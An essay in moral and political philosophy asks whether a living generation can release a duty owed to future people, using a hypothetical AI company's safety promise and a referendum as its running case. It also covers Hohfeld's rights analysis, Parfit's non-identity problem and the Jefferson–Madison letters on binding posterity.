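# Whether a present generation may waive obligations owed to future generations

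## What it means to release someone from a duty to future people

Philosophical work on intergenerational justice, or what people living at different times owe one another, mostly asks how much the living should leave to later generations, such as how stable a climate, how much forest and how little debt. A narrower question is whether the living can end a duty of this sort once they have it. People often release each other from duties by saying "forget it" or signing a form. But some duties exist mainly for the sake of people not yet born. Does the fact that only the living can vote, legislate or sign give them the authority to end those duties?

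Suppose a company called Larkfield develops AI systems. It publicly promises not to build one particular system, which could redesign itself without human help, until someone can show that it is safe. Larkfield explains that the promise is chiefly for later generations, since a mistake might be impossible to undo and most of the people who would have to live with it have not been born. Its government writes the promise into the company's operating licence. Ten years later, nobody has shown the system to be safe, but Larkfield wants to build it anyway. It asks for a worldwide referendum, so that people in other countries also have a say, and 81 per cent vote to release it from the promise. The question is whether the vote ended Larkfield's duty.

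### An ordinary promise

Ruth promises her neighbour Ismail that she will water his tomatoes in August. On the account used in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens 2016), she creates an obligation by communicating the intention of hereby undertaking one. Saying "I'll probably be around in August" would not have created one. Ruth owes this duty to Ismail, so if the plants die because she went to the beach, she has wronged him but not the cousin who was hoping for a jar of sauce. Philosophers call this a directed duty and call Ismail the claim-holder. An undirected duty is owed to nobody in particular. People who think it wrong to let a species die out, whether or not anyone would miss it, often have something like this in mind.

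Then Ismail phones to say that his trip is off and Ruth needn't bother. Her duty ends there, and if she stays at home she owes him no apology or compensation. Ismail's call is a waiver, or release, an act by which the claim-holder, or an agent he has authorised, ends a duty so that not performing it wrongs no one. Neither Ruth nor the other households on the street could have waived the duty on his behalf, even if all the households had voted to do so.

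### The claim and the power to end it

Ismail has both a claim and a power here. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld explained the difference in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), where he complained that lawyers use the word "right" for several distinct relations. In the strict sense, a right is a claim, and every claim corresponds to a duty that someone else has: if X has a right that Y stay off his land, Y has a duty toward X to stay off. A power is the ability to change by one's own choice who owes what to whom. For example, an owner can extinguish his own interest in a thing by abandoning it, and a creditor can give an agent the power to discharge a debt that a third person owes the creditor. Hohfeld called the lack of a power a "disability" and protection from another's power an "immunity".

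So Ismail has a claim that Ruth water the tomatoes and also a power to extinguish that claim. A person can have one without the other. Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, discusses an adult in a coma, who can waive nothing but presumably still has a claim that others not assault or rob him. He also discusses workers whom the law, for their own protection, prevents from waiving their claim to safe conditions. A surrogate who makes decisions for an incompetent patient has the power without the claim.

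Hohfeld distinguished having a power from being free to use it. A landowner who has contracted with Y never to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z, and the sale is valid even though it breaks his contract. Similarly, the claim that the voters would do wrong by releasing Larkfield from its duty differs from the claim that they cannot release it, which means the duty would remain in force whatever the vote. The argument below is for the second, stronger claim.

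He also wanted lawyers to keep facts apart from the legal relations that facts bring about. A count of 81 per cent is a fact. Whether it ends anything depends on some rule that gives such a count that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this into its definition of a power, as an ability "within a set of rules" to alter one's own or another's position. Under the rules of its own legal system, Larkfield's government very likely has the power to strike the promise out of the licence. Whether anyone alive has a matching moral power is a further question, and it is the one at issue. (Hohfeld wrote only about law, but Sreenivasan holds that the core features of a claim are common to law and morals.)

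### Five things that look like release

Larkfield could end up building the system in several ways that involve no waiver at all.

The simplest case is breach, where the company builds the system without being released from its duty. Sreenivasan takes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart a list of the powers that make up full control over someone else's duty. The claim-holder can waive the duty beforehand, choose whether to enforce it after a breach, and waive the compensation owed for the breach. If the claim-holder waives the duty beforehand, there is nothing to enforce or compensate. After a breach, the company owes a remedy until the claim-holder chooses not to require one. In Larkfield's case, the remedy might be shutting the system down or setting money aside to cover the damage. The promise also still binds the company, so wrongly building one version does not free it to build the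 next.

Non-enforcement is harder to tell from release, because the two would look much the same to Larkfield. After the vote the government deletes the clause from the licence and the regulator closes its file, so the company no longer faces enforcement. But a creditor who never sues is still a creditor, and here the state may not even be the creditor. It has given up its own means of compelling Larkfield, but that doesn't cancel what Larkfield owes to later people. Sreenivasan considers a similar question in criminal law, where a public prosecutor controls whether an assault comes to court. Do people then owe it to each other not to commit assault, or only to the public at large? On his theory the answer depends on why the prosecutor has that control. Each individual holds a claim if the reason is that individuals are safest that way, but not if the reason is consistency in the administration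 of justice. Control over enforcement therefore doesn't settle who holds the claim. If later people hold one against Larkfield, the company still owes them everything it owed before the vote.

Suppose that an epidemic breaks out and only the forbidden system could find a treatment in time. Larkfield builds it, and nearly everyone thinks this was right. This is an override, the justified non-performance of a duty that still exists. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick observed that when keeping a promise burdens the promiser far more than it benefits the other party, many conscientious people think the promise "ought rather to be broken than kept". Because the duty still exists, Larkfield may owe something for not performing it. It should probably build no more than the emergency requires and return to its promise afterwards, neither of which it would owe if the claim-holders had released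 it. The referendum can matter here because it is some evidence of how badly the living want the system. This weighs against the claim of later people, which still has its own weight.

An override can even be for the claim-holder's own good. Sidgwick imagines a promiser who later sees reason to think that the promised thing will injure the recipient, who still demands it. If the thing is poison, surely nobody would say that the promiser must hand it over, but Sidgwick could find no clear place to draw the line in milder cases. Larkfield's managers might similarly reason that later generations will be worse off without the system, so building it is a kindness to them. If they are right, that could justify building it, but it wouldn't mean that later generations had agreed.

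A duty can expire without anyone's agreement. Larkfield bound itself only until someone could show that the system was safe, so if an examiner shows this in year ten, the duty ends. A vote declaring the system safe would not end it, because a vote shows only what voters believe. In Hohfeld's terms, the vote is at best an evidential fact, one that gives some ground for inferring another, and on a technical question it is weak evidence.

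A duty may also expire less clearly, when circumstances change. Suppose three rivals have already built systems like the forbidden one, so that Larkfield's restraint now protects hardly anybody. Sidgwick reports that some people think every engagement binds only while material circumstances stay substantially the same. He thought this view made the duty much less definite, understandably, since a promiser can nearly always find some circumstance that has changed. A promisee who can be reached can settle the matter by releasing the promiser, and ought to do so. But two sections earlier, under the heading *Is, then, this obligation intuitively seen to be independent and certain?*, Sidgwick had set aside as exceptional the promisee who is dead or otherwise "incapable of granting release". He expected most people to fall back on what they sincerely believed the absent person would have wanted.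 He admitted that this makes the obligation very vague, and that some people therefore keep to the letter of the promise while others say it has lapsed. He was thinking of the dead and of people temporarily out of reach. The unborn are a harder case because, unlike the dead, they have never had wishes.

Last, Larkfield might ask only to amend its promise, changing "safe" to "as safe as rival systems". An amendment keeps the duty but changes its content. Larkfield can tighten the terms without anyone's permission, because that only adds to what it owes. Loosening them is a partial waiver and requires the same power as a full one. Ismail can agree that watering twice a week is enough, but Ruth can't agree to that for him. Unless someone with the power to waive the duty agrees, the old terms still bind, and Larkfield breaches them whenever it meets only the new standard.

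A promiser might, however, keep the power to amend from the start. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* defends the view that someone can take on an obligation to another person, which the paper calls a commitment, while keeping the power to release herself from it. This is widely considered incoherent, on the grounds that a person who can cancel an obligation at will was never under one. If Larkfield's original statement had included the words "we may revise this policy", the company might never have needed the voters, and the dispute would be over how much it had promised. This is one reason the exact wording of real AI companies' commitments matters.

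### Which generation

A "generation" here means everyone alive at one time. The living are all those alive when a decision is taken, babies included, and future people are those who will exist but have not been born by then. In everyday talk the word usually means people of about the same age, such as pensioners or people in their twenties, and the two senses are easy to confuse. In the everyday sense several generations are alive together, and the old can bargain with the young or outvote them. Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, divides this sense further into age groups, which people pass through, and birth cohorts, such as everyone born between 1945 and 1955, in which they stay for life.

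The line between future and living people moves over time. A girl who is six on the day of the referendum was a future person when Larkfield made its promise, but she is alive now. She may well hold a claim against the company, though she is too young to vote.

### The argument against the living's authority

The case against the referendum has four premises.

1. The commitment creates a duty that the company owes at least partly to future people.
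2. Only the person to whom someone owes a duty, or someone with authority to act for that person, can release it.
3. The living are not those future people.
4. The living have no authority to release the duty for them.

So the living cannot release it. In Hohfeld's terms they are under a disability, and future people have an immunity.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it concerns only what Larkfield owes to future people. One person can owe the same thing to two others at once. In Sreenivasan's example, someone owes it to both his fiancée and his mother to be at the church on time, and if his mother releases him, he still owes it to his fiancée. In the same way, the 81 per cent can give up whatever Larkfield owes to them. The conclusion also leaves open that Larkfield may build the system some day, because the duty to future people could still expire or be overridden.

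Premise 1 is open to doubt because some philosophers deny that people who don't exist yet can hold claims. A second doubt has nothing to do with the future. Suppose you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100. On Sreenivasan's view, your brother ordinarily holds the claim and can release you, while your sister holds no claim, although the money is for her. (He allows that she might hold one if she had the power to enforce payment.) Larkfield made its promise to the public of its day, for the benefit of people to come. If those people are in your sister's position, the living are in your brother's and can waive the duty. A defender of premise 1 has to say that Larkfield's duty has a source besides the promise, perhaps the harm that the system could do to later people. Someone could also hold, as Meijers reports that some do, that obligations concerning the future are impersonal.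 The duty would then have no claim-holder, which may not help Larkfield, since no one could release it.

Anyone who accepts that some commitments let the person bound by them release themselves will think Premise 2 is false of those commitments, even though it sounds close to a definition. Legislatures also repeal duties without asking everyone those duties protected. The usual reply is that repeal ends the legal duty but may leave a moral one in place, which is hard to assess without knowing where the moral duty came from.

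Premise 3 is obviously true of individuals, but it is open to doubt if we treat a people, or humanity, as a single continuing body whose present members act in its name, much as today's directors can bind a company for years. Even then, there may be limits to what present members can waive. The philosopher Jonathan Kwan argues that a people cannot permanently waive its right to self-determination while it continues to exist, and that even a people that chooses to dissolve owes itself a duty of ecological sustainability until it is gone.

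Most critics will probably challenge Premise 4, because parents and guardians do act for those who cannot act for themselves. Sreenivasan describes such powers as held in trust, an arrangement in which the patient still holds the claim and the surrogate has the power to waive it because this serves the patient's interests. Only the living could hold that power for the unborn, but that doesn't show that they do. As trustees they would also have a conflict of interest, since the voters in Larkfield's referendum expect to gain from the release they are granting. A hospital would scrutinize a surrogate with such a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry also describes the difference in power between the living and later people as permanent, because remote future people cannot affect how well the living fare.

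## Whether people not yet born hold claims that could be waived

Philosophers who accept premise 1, that Larkfield owes its duty at least partly to future people, disagree about what a claim is. This matters for whether Larkfield can be released from the duty, because a theory of why someone has a claim usually implies who can give it up.

### Claims as control

On one account, the Will Theory, a person who holds a claim controls someone else's duty. Ismail has a claim that Ruth water his tomatoes because he can insist that she do it or release her from the duty. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner applied this theory to future generations, in work summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose Ruth buries a drum of weedkiller that will start to leak in 150 years. On this view, the people living near the leak have no claim against her, because they will be born after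 her death and can never exercise control over what she does. If burying the drum is wrong, it must be for some reason other than a duty she owes to them.

Companies complicate this because they can outlive everyone who works for them. A woman born eighty years after the referendum might find Larkfield still in business and bound by its promise, and she could then hold the company to the promise or release it, like anyone else. But if Larkfield had already built the system before she was born, that power would come too late to do her much good.

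Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, concede that the account is somewhat counterintuitive. Suppose someone sets a time bomb today that is certain to kill an adult who will come into existence, fully formed, tomorrow. She has no rights today, but she will have a right not to be killed when the bomb goes off. Steiner and Vallentyne think it at least arguable that the bomber wrongs her, but they leave the question open. They also note that young children usually have no rights on this account, which many people would take as a reason to look for another.

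### Claims that begin later

A duty that binds someone today can rest on a right that will exist only later. The usual reference for this view is Axel Gosseries's *On Future Generations' Future Rights* (2008). People alive in 2150 will have rights that protect their interests then, and people can damage those interests now. If seriously damaging someone's interests can violate her rights, then a person acting today can violate the rights that people will have in 2150. This argument doesn't require the unborn to have rights already.

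Wolf, in *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law*, illustrates the idea with a crime planned before its victim is born. Alph arranges for money that Beth will be entitled to at a certain age to go to his own children instead, and the transfer happens long after his death. Alph's friends might have given him permission, but that would have changed nothing for Beth. Only she could excuse him, and only once she was old enough to understand what she was giving up.

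It doesn't matter that Alph had no idea who Beth would be. Wolf borrows a remark from the philosopher Annette Baier, that a teacher has obligations to her students, whoever they may be. The same goes for waiver. This year's class might excuse the teacher from Friday's lesson, but it can't excuse her from teaching the class that arrives next September. Herstein (2009), in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*, describes a more technical version as the leading approach: a general rule confers rights on people as instances of a type, much as a law about tenants covers next year's tenants. (Herstein has doubts about the metaphysics.)

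Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, objects to pairing a duty with a right that never exists at the same time. Alph, who has the duty, is gone before Beth exists to hold the right. Campos concludes that the rights behind our duties about the future must belong to people alive now. This account would suit Larkfield best, since it gives the living rights of their own to waive. But if each living person holds such a right, the 19 per cent who voted against release have not waived theirs, and neither has any baby. The time bomb is also a fairly strong reason to think that a duty and its right need not overlap in time.

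### Claims as protection

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tied rights to interests, so that a being can have rights if things can go well or badly for it. Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, retells Feinberg's case of a criminal who hides a bomb in a kindergarten closet and sets it to go off in six years. It kills or maims dozens of five-year-olds, none of whom existed when he set the timer. He couldn't have known who they would be, but he had every reason to expect children in that room, and children have an interest in not being killed or maimed.

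This account lets a surrogate waive a person's claim, but only for a reason based on that person's interests. A guardian can agree to a painful operation because the child needs it, but can't sign away the child's inheritance to pay for a new kitchen. If the living had such authority, they would have to show that releasing Larkfield was good for later people, and they can't show that by pointing out that 81 per cent of voters want the system.

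Steiner and Vallentyne also describe a hybrid theory, developed by Vallentyne, in which a person's choices take priority over her interests. A person has a right against an act if she has validly refused it, or if she has not validly consented and the act is against her interests. Future people have neither refused nor consented to anything, so their rights depend only on their interests. The vote therefore doesn't change whether later people have a right against the system. They have one if the system would be bad for them, and if it would be good for them they have none, so Larkfield needs no release.

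### Who could release Larkfield

| What the duty rests on | Who holds the claim | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the duty | Whoever controls it, which rules out people born after the duty-bearer is gone | Whoever controls it, if anyone does |
| A right that begins later | The later person, once she exists | Only she, and only then |
| Future people's interests | Future people | Someone with authority to act for them, and for their good |
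| Rights of people alive now | The living | Each living person, for herself |
| Nothing that anyone is owed (an undirected duty) | Nobody | Nobody |

The control account is the awkward case, because it equates holding a claim with controlling a duty. If the living controlled Larkfield's duty, they would hold the claim and could waive it. But someone would first have to show that the living control it, and future people's lack of control is no evidence of that. A newborn controls nobody's duties either, and that doesn't give the neighbours control of them.

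### Whether the living may simply change their minds

Larkfield's lawyers have a better argument than any of this. They can argue that if nobody in the future holds a claim, the restraint was the living's own commitment, much like a New Year's resolution, and they may revise it without anyone's permission.

In *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, Narveson denies that the living have literal duties to future generations. He thinks they should do something for later people if and only if they like the idea of those people flourishing, have reason to expect them to exist, and can help. He admits that the living should not injure other people, but says that nobody can be owed a duty before they exist.

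If Narveson is right, premise 1 is false and the argument against the referendum fails. But this gives the referendum little support, because on his view Larkfield had no obligation to later people for the vote to release it from. As far as they are concerned, Larkfield could have gone ahead with 8 per cent support as easily as with 81. The vote would matter only because Larkfield also made its promise to the people who were voting. It is also hard to see how Narveson would answer the kindergarten bomber, who could also say that when he set the timer, there was nobody yet for him to have duties to.

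Others may think that the duty is real but owed to nobody. A person who believes it wrong to wipe out a species doesn't suppose that she could make it right by changing her mind, or that a unanimous vote could. Steiner and Vallentyne, who confine justice to what people owe each other, accept that an act might wrong nobody and still be impermissible. So the lack of a claim-holder doesn't let people cancel a duty at will, as they could a resolution. Whether they can cancel it depends on where it came from. If it came from the danger of the system, and not only from Larkfield's promise, nobody created it by deciding anything, and it's unclear why a decision should be able to end it.

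### People who owe their existence to the choice

A duty that comes from danger faces a puzzle of its own, the non-identity problem. In the best-known example, from Derek Parfit's "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have conceived a different child from a different egg and sperm, and this boy would never have existed. So her choice wasn't worse for him, though friends who had urged her to wait might say it was, and it's hard to say who has a complaint.

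Large policies have the same effect on more people, because they change who meets whom and when couples conceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission estimate that the student exchange programme Erasmus may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably not otherwise have been born. Parfit thinks that one or two centuries after a major policy is adopted, no one in the community will be a person who would have existed without it. If Larkfield builds its system and the system causes a disaster in 200 years, the survivors will be people who would not have existed had Larkfield kept its promise.

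The problem has limits, and Parfit marked two of them in an earlier essay, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. The essay compares a community that chooses a risky energy policy with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Each choice leads to a catastrophe two centuries later. The policy changes who is born, but the missed check plausibly doesn't, so the technician's victims would have existed anyway and can say that he made things worse for them. A Larkfield engineer who skips a safety test looks like the technician. The decision to build the system looks more like the policy, at least if the harm is far off. If the system fails within a few years, most of its victims will be people who would have existed whatever Larkfield did.

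The other limit is in the last footnote, where Parfit says that his remarks don't apply to promising or political representation, only to general obligations to benefit people and not to harm them. This leaves premise 1 difficult to defend. The non-identity problem doesn't affect what Larkfield owes because it promised, but the living received the promise and may be the ones entitled to waive that obligation. What Larkfield owes because the system is dangerous is more likely to be owed to future people, but the non-identity problem does apply to it.

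### Forgiveness after the fact

If future people do have a claim, those who are glad to be alive might waive it. Parfit describes a middle-aged man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born. His early years had been hard, but his life was now well worth living, and he was outraged at the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. Someone might object that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life. Parfit says the man could reply that he waived this right, which would undermine the objection.

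Parfit thinks that people living with the results of a reckless resource policy might say the same. But nobody can assume they all would, he adds, so their rights may still provide some objection. Crespi, an American law professor, is less cautious. He considers a policy of sealing high-level radioactive waste in steel barrels that might last 200 years and dropping them in the Pacific. He argues that nearly everyone born after the consequences had spread would endorse the policy, because without it they would not exist. Crespi calls such policies "ethically self-validating". He makes an exception for people born in the transitional years whose identities the policy doesn't alter. An early failure of Larkfield's system would affect these people.

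James Woodward's answer, as Magnusson reports it, begins with an airline that refuses to sell a ticket to a man called Smith because he is black. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The refusal saved Smith's life but still wronged him, so an act can violate someone's right without leaving him worse off. Woodward compares creating a person whose rights you know you can't fulfil to making a promise you know you can't keep.

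Smith may be very glad that he missed the flight, and he could still sue the airline. Being glad of the outcome is different from waiving a claim, and the man who wrote to *The Times* had, strictly, only said that he was glad. Magnusson also doubts that approval afterwards can justify anything. If a patient wakes from emergency surgery and objects to it on religious grounds, the objection doesn't make the operation wrong in retrospect, provided the surgeon had good reason to expect agreement. But then it is hard to see how a patient's thanks could have made it right.

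The man's waiver still has something in its favor, since a claim-holder can release someone from what he owes for a breach even after it has happened. Rendall (2011), in *Non-Identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, thinks that allowing even this might be too generous. If a thousand people apply for ten apartments and tenants may waive their right to a habitable home, the ten who sign will be glad they did, because the landlord would otherwise have chosen someone else. But the landlord will have got away with letting ten squalid apartments. Laws often stop tenants from signing away such rights, and Rendall thinks future people should not be allowed to do so either. Some will find this paternalistic, especially since the man, at least, knows what his own childhood was like.

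None of this helps Larkfield's voters much. Even if waiver after the fact works, only the man himself could write his letter, not the politician. The voters can only predict that later people will forgive. A later generation could not waive its members' claims by majority either, because on Herstein's view a generation is not a group with interests of its own, any more than the passengers on a broken-down train are. Each person would have to waive for herself, and anyone who refused would keep her claim.

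Parfit himself thinks it would have been better if the mother had waited, because she could then have given a different child a better start. The objection isn't made on her son's behalf, so he can't withdraw it. Parfit extends this to resource policy, where he thinks the objection is just as strong as it would be if the same people existed either way. If he is right, a serious objection would remain even after a letter from every person born after the referendum. The duty behind it would probably be undirected, though, and premise 1 requires a duty owed to someone.

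### If nobody comes afterwards

Extinction is different because it leaves no future people to object. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, nobody dies early, and human history ends when they die. If this choice is wrong, it is hard to say whom it wrongs. A right that begins later needs someone later to hold it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that anyone has a right to exist as implausible. So premise 1 looks false in this case.

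There might still be an undirected duty to see that humanity continues. Parfit mentions pessimists who think it wrong to inflict on children the suffering that most lives contain, and replies that later people would be able to prevent most of that suffering. If the duty exists, living people aren't released from it by all choosing the long life, because they never had the power to waive it.

Wolf quotes a thought experiment by Toby Page, in which a solar energy project makes everyone rich for two centuries and then causes the sun to explode. The people alive on the last day have a claim not to be killed, even though they were born long after the project began, unless the non-identity problem defeats it. The people who would have come after them have no claim, because they are never born. For Larkfield, this oddly implies that a system that ruined the world and left miserable survivors for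 a thousand years would wrong far more people than one that killed everyone next spring. Most people would think extinction at least as bad, so they must be relying on something besides the claims of those it affects. An argument based on claims therefore gives the weakest protection against extinction, the case that worries many people most.

### What Larkfield owes to both

Living and future people can hold a claim together. The Philippine constitution requires the state to protect the people's right to a balanced and healthful ecology. In 1993, in a suit over timber contracts, the country's Supreme Court held that this right belongs to future as well as present citizens. If every living Filipino agreed to the logging, they would give up only their own part of the right. On the court's reading, future citizens, who have not agreed to anything, would still hold the rest.

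How much the living achieve by giving up their share depends on whether the duty can be divided. If Larkfield had promised a sum of money, half for people alive now and half in reserve for people born later, the living could renounce their half. A duty not to build something can't be divided that way. Like the bridegroom whose mother excuses him, Larkfield either does all it owes or breaks its duty. So the later people's share is enough on its own to make building the system a breach.

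The release would still have some effect. If the system harmed a woman who had voted for it, she could hardly demand compensation from Larkfield, while a man who had voted against it could. The release might also make the remaining duty easier to override. Floris (2026) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, must accept that distant future people already hold rights, but less stringent ones than people alive today, if they believe in individual rights at all. If so, an emergency too small to justify the system before the vote might justify it afterwards.

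## Jefferson and Madison on what one generation may do to the next

Larkfield's voters can give up their own share of what the company owes, but not any share owed to later people. Thomas Jefferson drew a similar line between generations in 1789, though he was thinking mostly about debt. He was then the American minister to France, and the French were writing a constitution. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September, he asked his friend, a member of the new American Congress, whether one generation has a right to bind another. He remarked that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seemed to have raised the question. Madison replied the following February.

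The Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025) presents the exchange as a debate over how long a constitution should last. But Jefferson first argues at length about borrowing, and that argument matters more for Larkfield because it concerns what the living may do to the people who come after them.

### From one man's field to a whole society

Jefferson starts from a premise he calls self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is the right to use property and take its fruits without depleting or damaging it. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may sell the apples but may not sell the trees for firewood. The premise was not new. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that natural-law writers had treated the earth as mankind's common stock since at least the seventeenth century, and that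 the idea was a cliché by Jefferson's day.

Jefferson argues that the earth belongs to the living, and he applies this principle first to one person. When a man dies, the land he occupied stops being his and goes back to society. Society's rules may pass it to his children or creditors, but they then hold it under those rules, not by natural right. So the man has no natural right to make the land answerable for his debts. If he had, he could spend in his lifetime what the land would yield for several generations, and the land would belong to the dead.

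The rights of a society, Jefferson says, can be no more than the sum of its members' rights, so if no individual can make his successors pay his debts, a society can't either. He asks Madison to imagine a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age together at 21 and die together at 55, just as the next generation comes of age. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. The next generation takes the land free of any debts they failed to repay.

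Jefferson sees a difference between an individual and a generation that strengthens his case. When a farmer dies in debt, his society can give his field to the creditor, but no higher authority exists to give a whole society's territory to anyone. He concludes that generations relate to each other as independent nations do, governed only by the law of nature.

A critic will attack Jefferson's move from individuals to a society. A football club still owes money for a stand it built before any of its present members joined, and perhaps a nation is like that. Jefferson could answer that the club outlives its members only because the law of the land allows it to, and that no such law governs nations. But this won't convince anyone who thinks a people exists in its own right.

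### Where the nineteen years come from

Real generations don't die on one day, so Jefferson counted a generation as gone when most of the people who were adults at the signing were dead. To calculate how long that would take, he used a table of 23,994 deaths, sorted by age, from the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which that many people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. It always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. This is much less than 34 years because most adults are well past 21. If he had counted children as well, the result would have been 24 years and 8 months.

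*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) provides the figures needed to redo Jefferson's calculation now that people live longer. A society with 100,000 births a year and the American death rates of 2024 would have 5,812,874 people aged 21 or over and 2,907,925 aged 51 or over. Those aged 51 or over are the survivors of the people who were adults 30 years earlier. They are almost exactly half as numerous as all adults, so the term is 30 years. With children included, it would be about 40. The actual American population, with its baby booms and immigrants, would give a somewhat different answer.

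In *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, Agmon (2016) cites an update by the philosopher Michael Otsuka that puts the term at 20 years. It is hard to get a figure that low by applying Jefferson's method to present-day death rates.

### A loan from Genoa

To show what he is ruling out, Jefferson supposes that Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed money from Genoese lenders to eat, drink and be merry. They would pay no interest for 19 years, and France would then pay 12⅝ per cent a year for ever.

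The odd rate of 12⅝ per cent comes from compounding interest at 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, 100 livres left unpaid for 19 years grows to 100 × 1.05¹⁹, or about 253 livres, and a year's interest on that is 12.63 livres. So the Genoese do almost exactly as well as they would from an ordinary loan at 5 per cent, while the borrowers pay nothing for 19 years, by which time most of them are dead. The whole cost falls on people who received none of the money. Jefferson says those people are "not at all" obliged to pay.

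Jefferson concludes that beyond 19 years neither a nation's representatives "nor even the whole nation itself assembled" can validly extend a debt. The size of the majority therefore makes no difference, because even a unanimous France would have been spending later generations' income. In Hohfeld's terms, the living are under a disability, meaning that they lack the power to bind later generations in this way, and the argument against Larkfield's referendum needs a disability of this kind.

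Jefferson wanted the French to write the rule into their constitution. Lenders would then know that they would lose anything unpaid after 19 years, and governments would find it harder to borrow for wars. He was less severe about existing debts. The interest on France's debt was a tiny fraction of the country's rents, so France could pay it, and he thought that whether to do so was a question of honour or expediency.

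### Why a power of repeal is not enough

The same reasoning, Jefferson thought, shows that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it for longer does so by force and not by right. One objection is that the living can repeal any law they dislike, so the laws they leave alone are theirs. Jefferson replied, as a debater's point, that offering repeal as an equivalent concedes the right it is supposed to match. He also argued that repeal isn't equivalent, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, factions take over the public councils and bribery corrupts them. If laws expire automatically, a law's supporters have to overcome these obstacles to renew it, instead of its opponents having to overcome them to repeal it.

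Agmon, reporting Otsuka's reading of Jefferson, adds the example of a foreign country that announces its laws now apply in the United States but allows Americans to repeal them by majority vote. Few Americans would think this offer gave the laws any authority.

### Madison's ledger

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea a great one, then explained why he doubted it. He divided a political society's acts into constitutions, laws with stipulations that the legislature can't revoke at will, and ordinary laws.

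Madison's objections to applying Jefferson's doctrine to constitutions were practical. A government revised so often would never gain the respect that comes with age, the revisions would breed factions, and if the renewal went wrong there might be no government at all for a time. He had a similar worry about ordinary laws. Most property rights depend on them, so those rights would lapse every 19 years unless people renewed the laws in time. Those who wanted to restore the old rights would fight those who wanted to change them, and property would lose value as the date approached.

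Madison thought Jefferson's doctrine failed in theory too for irrevocable laws, such as those for public debts. If nature gives the earth to the living, he argued, it gives them the earth only in its natural state, without the drained fields and harbours. The dead made those improvements, and whoever benefits from them takes on an obligation that can be met only by carrying out the will of the dead that came with them. Some debts also benefit people not yet born. Repelling a conquest spares many generations its evils, and Madison thought the United States might have incurred its debt principally for posterity. Nineteen years might not be long enough to pay off such debts. Fairness, he said, requires only that the debits against the living not exceed the advances the dead made to them.

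Larkfield's lawyers would do better with Madison than with Jefferson. They could argue that the forbidden system is an advance to posterity, like the war debt, and that later people who enjoy its medicines can hardly complain of its risks. But nobody has shown the system to be safe, so nobody knows how large the burden on later people would be, and those estimating it expect to profit. Madison doubted that many national encumbrances would pass his test. The test is whether the burden on later people is fair, so passing it could at most help to justify overriding the obligation to them. It would not show that anyone had released the company from that obligation.

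As a basis for release from obligations, Madison offers tacit consent, which he says we may infer wherever no positive dissent appears. He thought civil society could not do without this idea, and his argument for it is good. He did not think the law of nature gives a majority the power to bind a minority. People must have agreed to majority rule, and strictly speaking every one of them must have. But nobody asks children to agree to it when they grow up, so unless they assent tacitly, no majority can bind them, including the majority that Jefferson wanted to count every 19 years.

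Hume attacked tacit consent in *Of the Original Contract* before Jefferson or Madison wrote. He argued that a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave his country, so his staying can't count as agreement. He compared this to claiming that a man agrees to obey a ship's captain by staying on board, when he was carried on asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

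Whether or not this is fair to Madison, his doctrine can't show that the unborn have assented. Silence counts as assent only if the silent person exists and could have objected effectively. People living under an old constitution meet the first condition, and perhaps the second if they can amend it. People born after Larkfield's referendum meet neither on the day of the vote. They might assent later by leaving things as they find them, but if Larkfield has built something that nobody can undo, their silence is no more assent than the sleeping passenger's.

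Madison wanted to keep Jefferson's principle. He said he would like to see it announced in American proceedings as a "salutary curb on the living generation" that would stop it from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors, though he had little hope of that. His praise for the principle as a curb is surprising, since Jefferson's letter is famous for freeing the living.

### Whose hold the vote would break

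Jefferson frees the living from the dead but denies them any power to burden later generations. These principles conflict when an earlier generation imposed a restraint to protect the unborn, because ending it might count either as exercising that freedom or as imposing a burden on those who come later.

This hardly arises in Larkfield's referendum as it stands, because about 83 per cent of the adults who received the promise would still be alive ten years later, based on the 2024 life table. If the company instead waited 35 years to ask, most of those adults would be dead.

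Jefferson's own list of what follows from his principle supports the view that the voters would be freeing themselves from rule by the dead. He thought a nation could change the use of land given permanently, long ago, to a church, hospital or college, because the legislature of the day could authorise such gifts only for its own time. Whoever endowed the college presumably did it for students not yet born, but on his view a later generation could still change the gift. Larkfield's promise looks similar, since people now dead tied up something valuable for the good of posterity. If naming the unborn as beneficiaries made a rule permanent, every founder would name them, and the dead would govern as before. Some of the voters in year 35 are also part of the posterity for whom the company made its promise.

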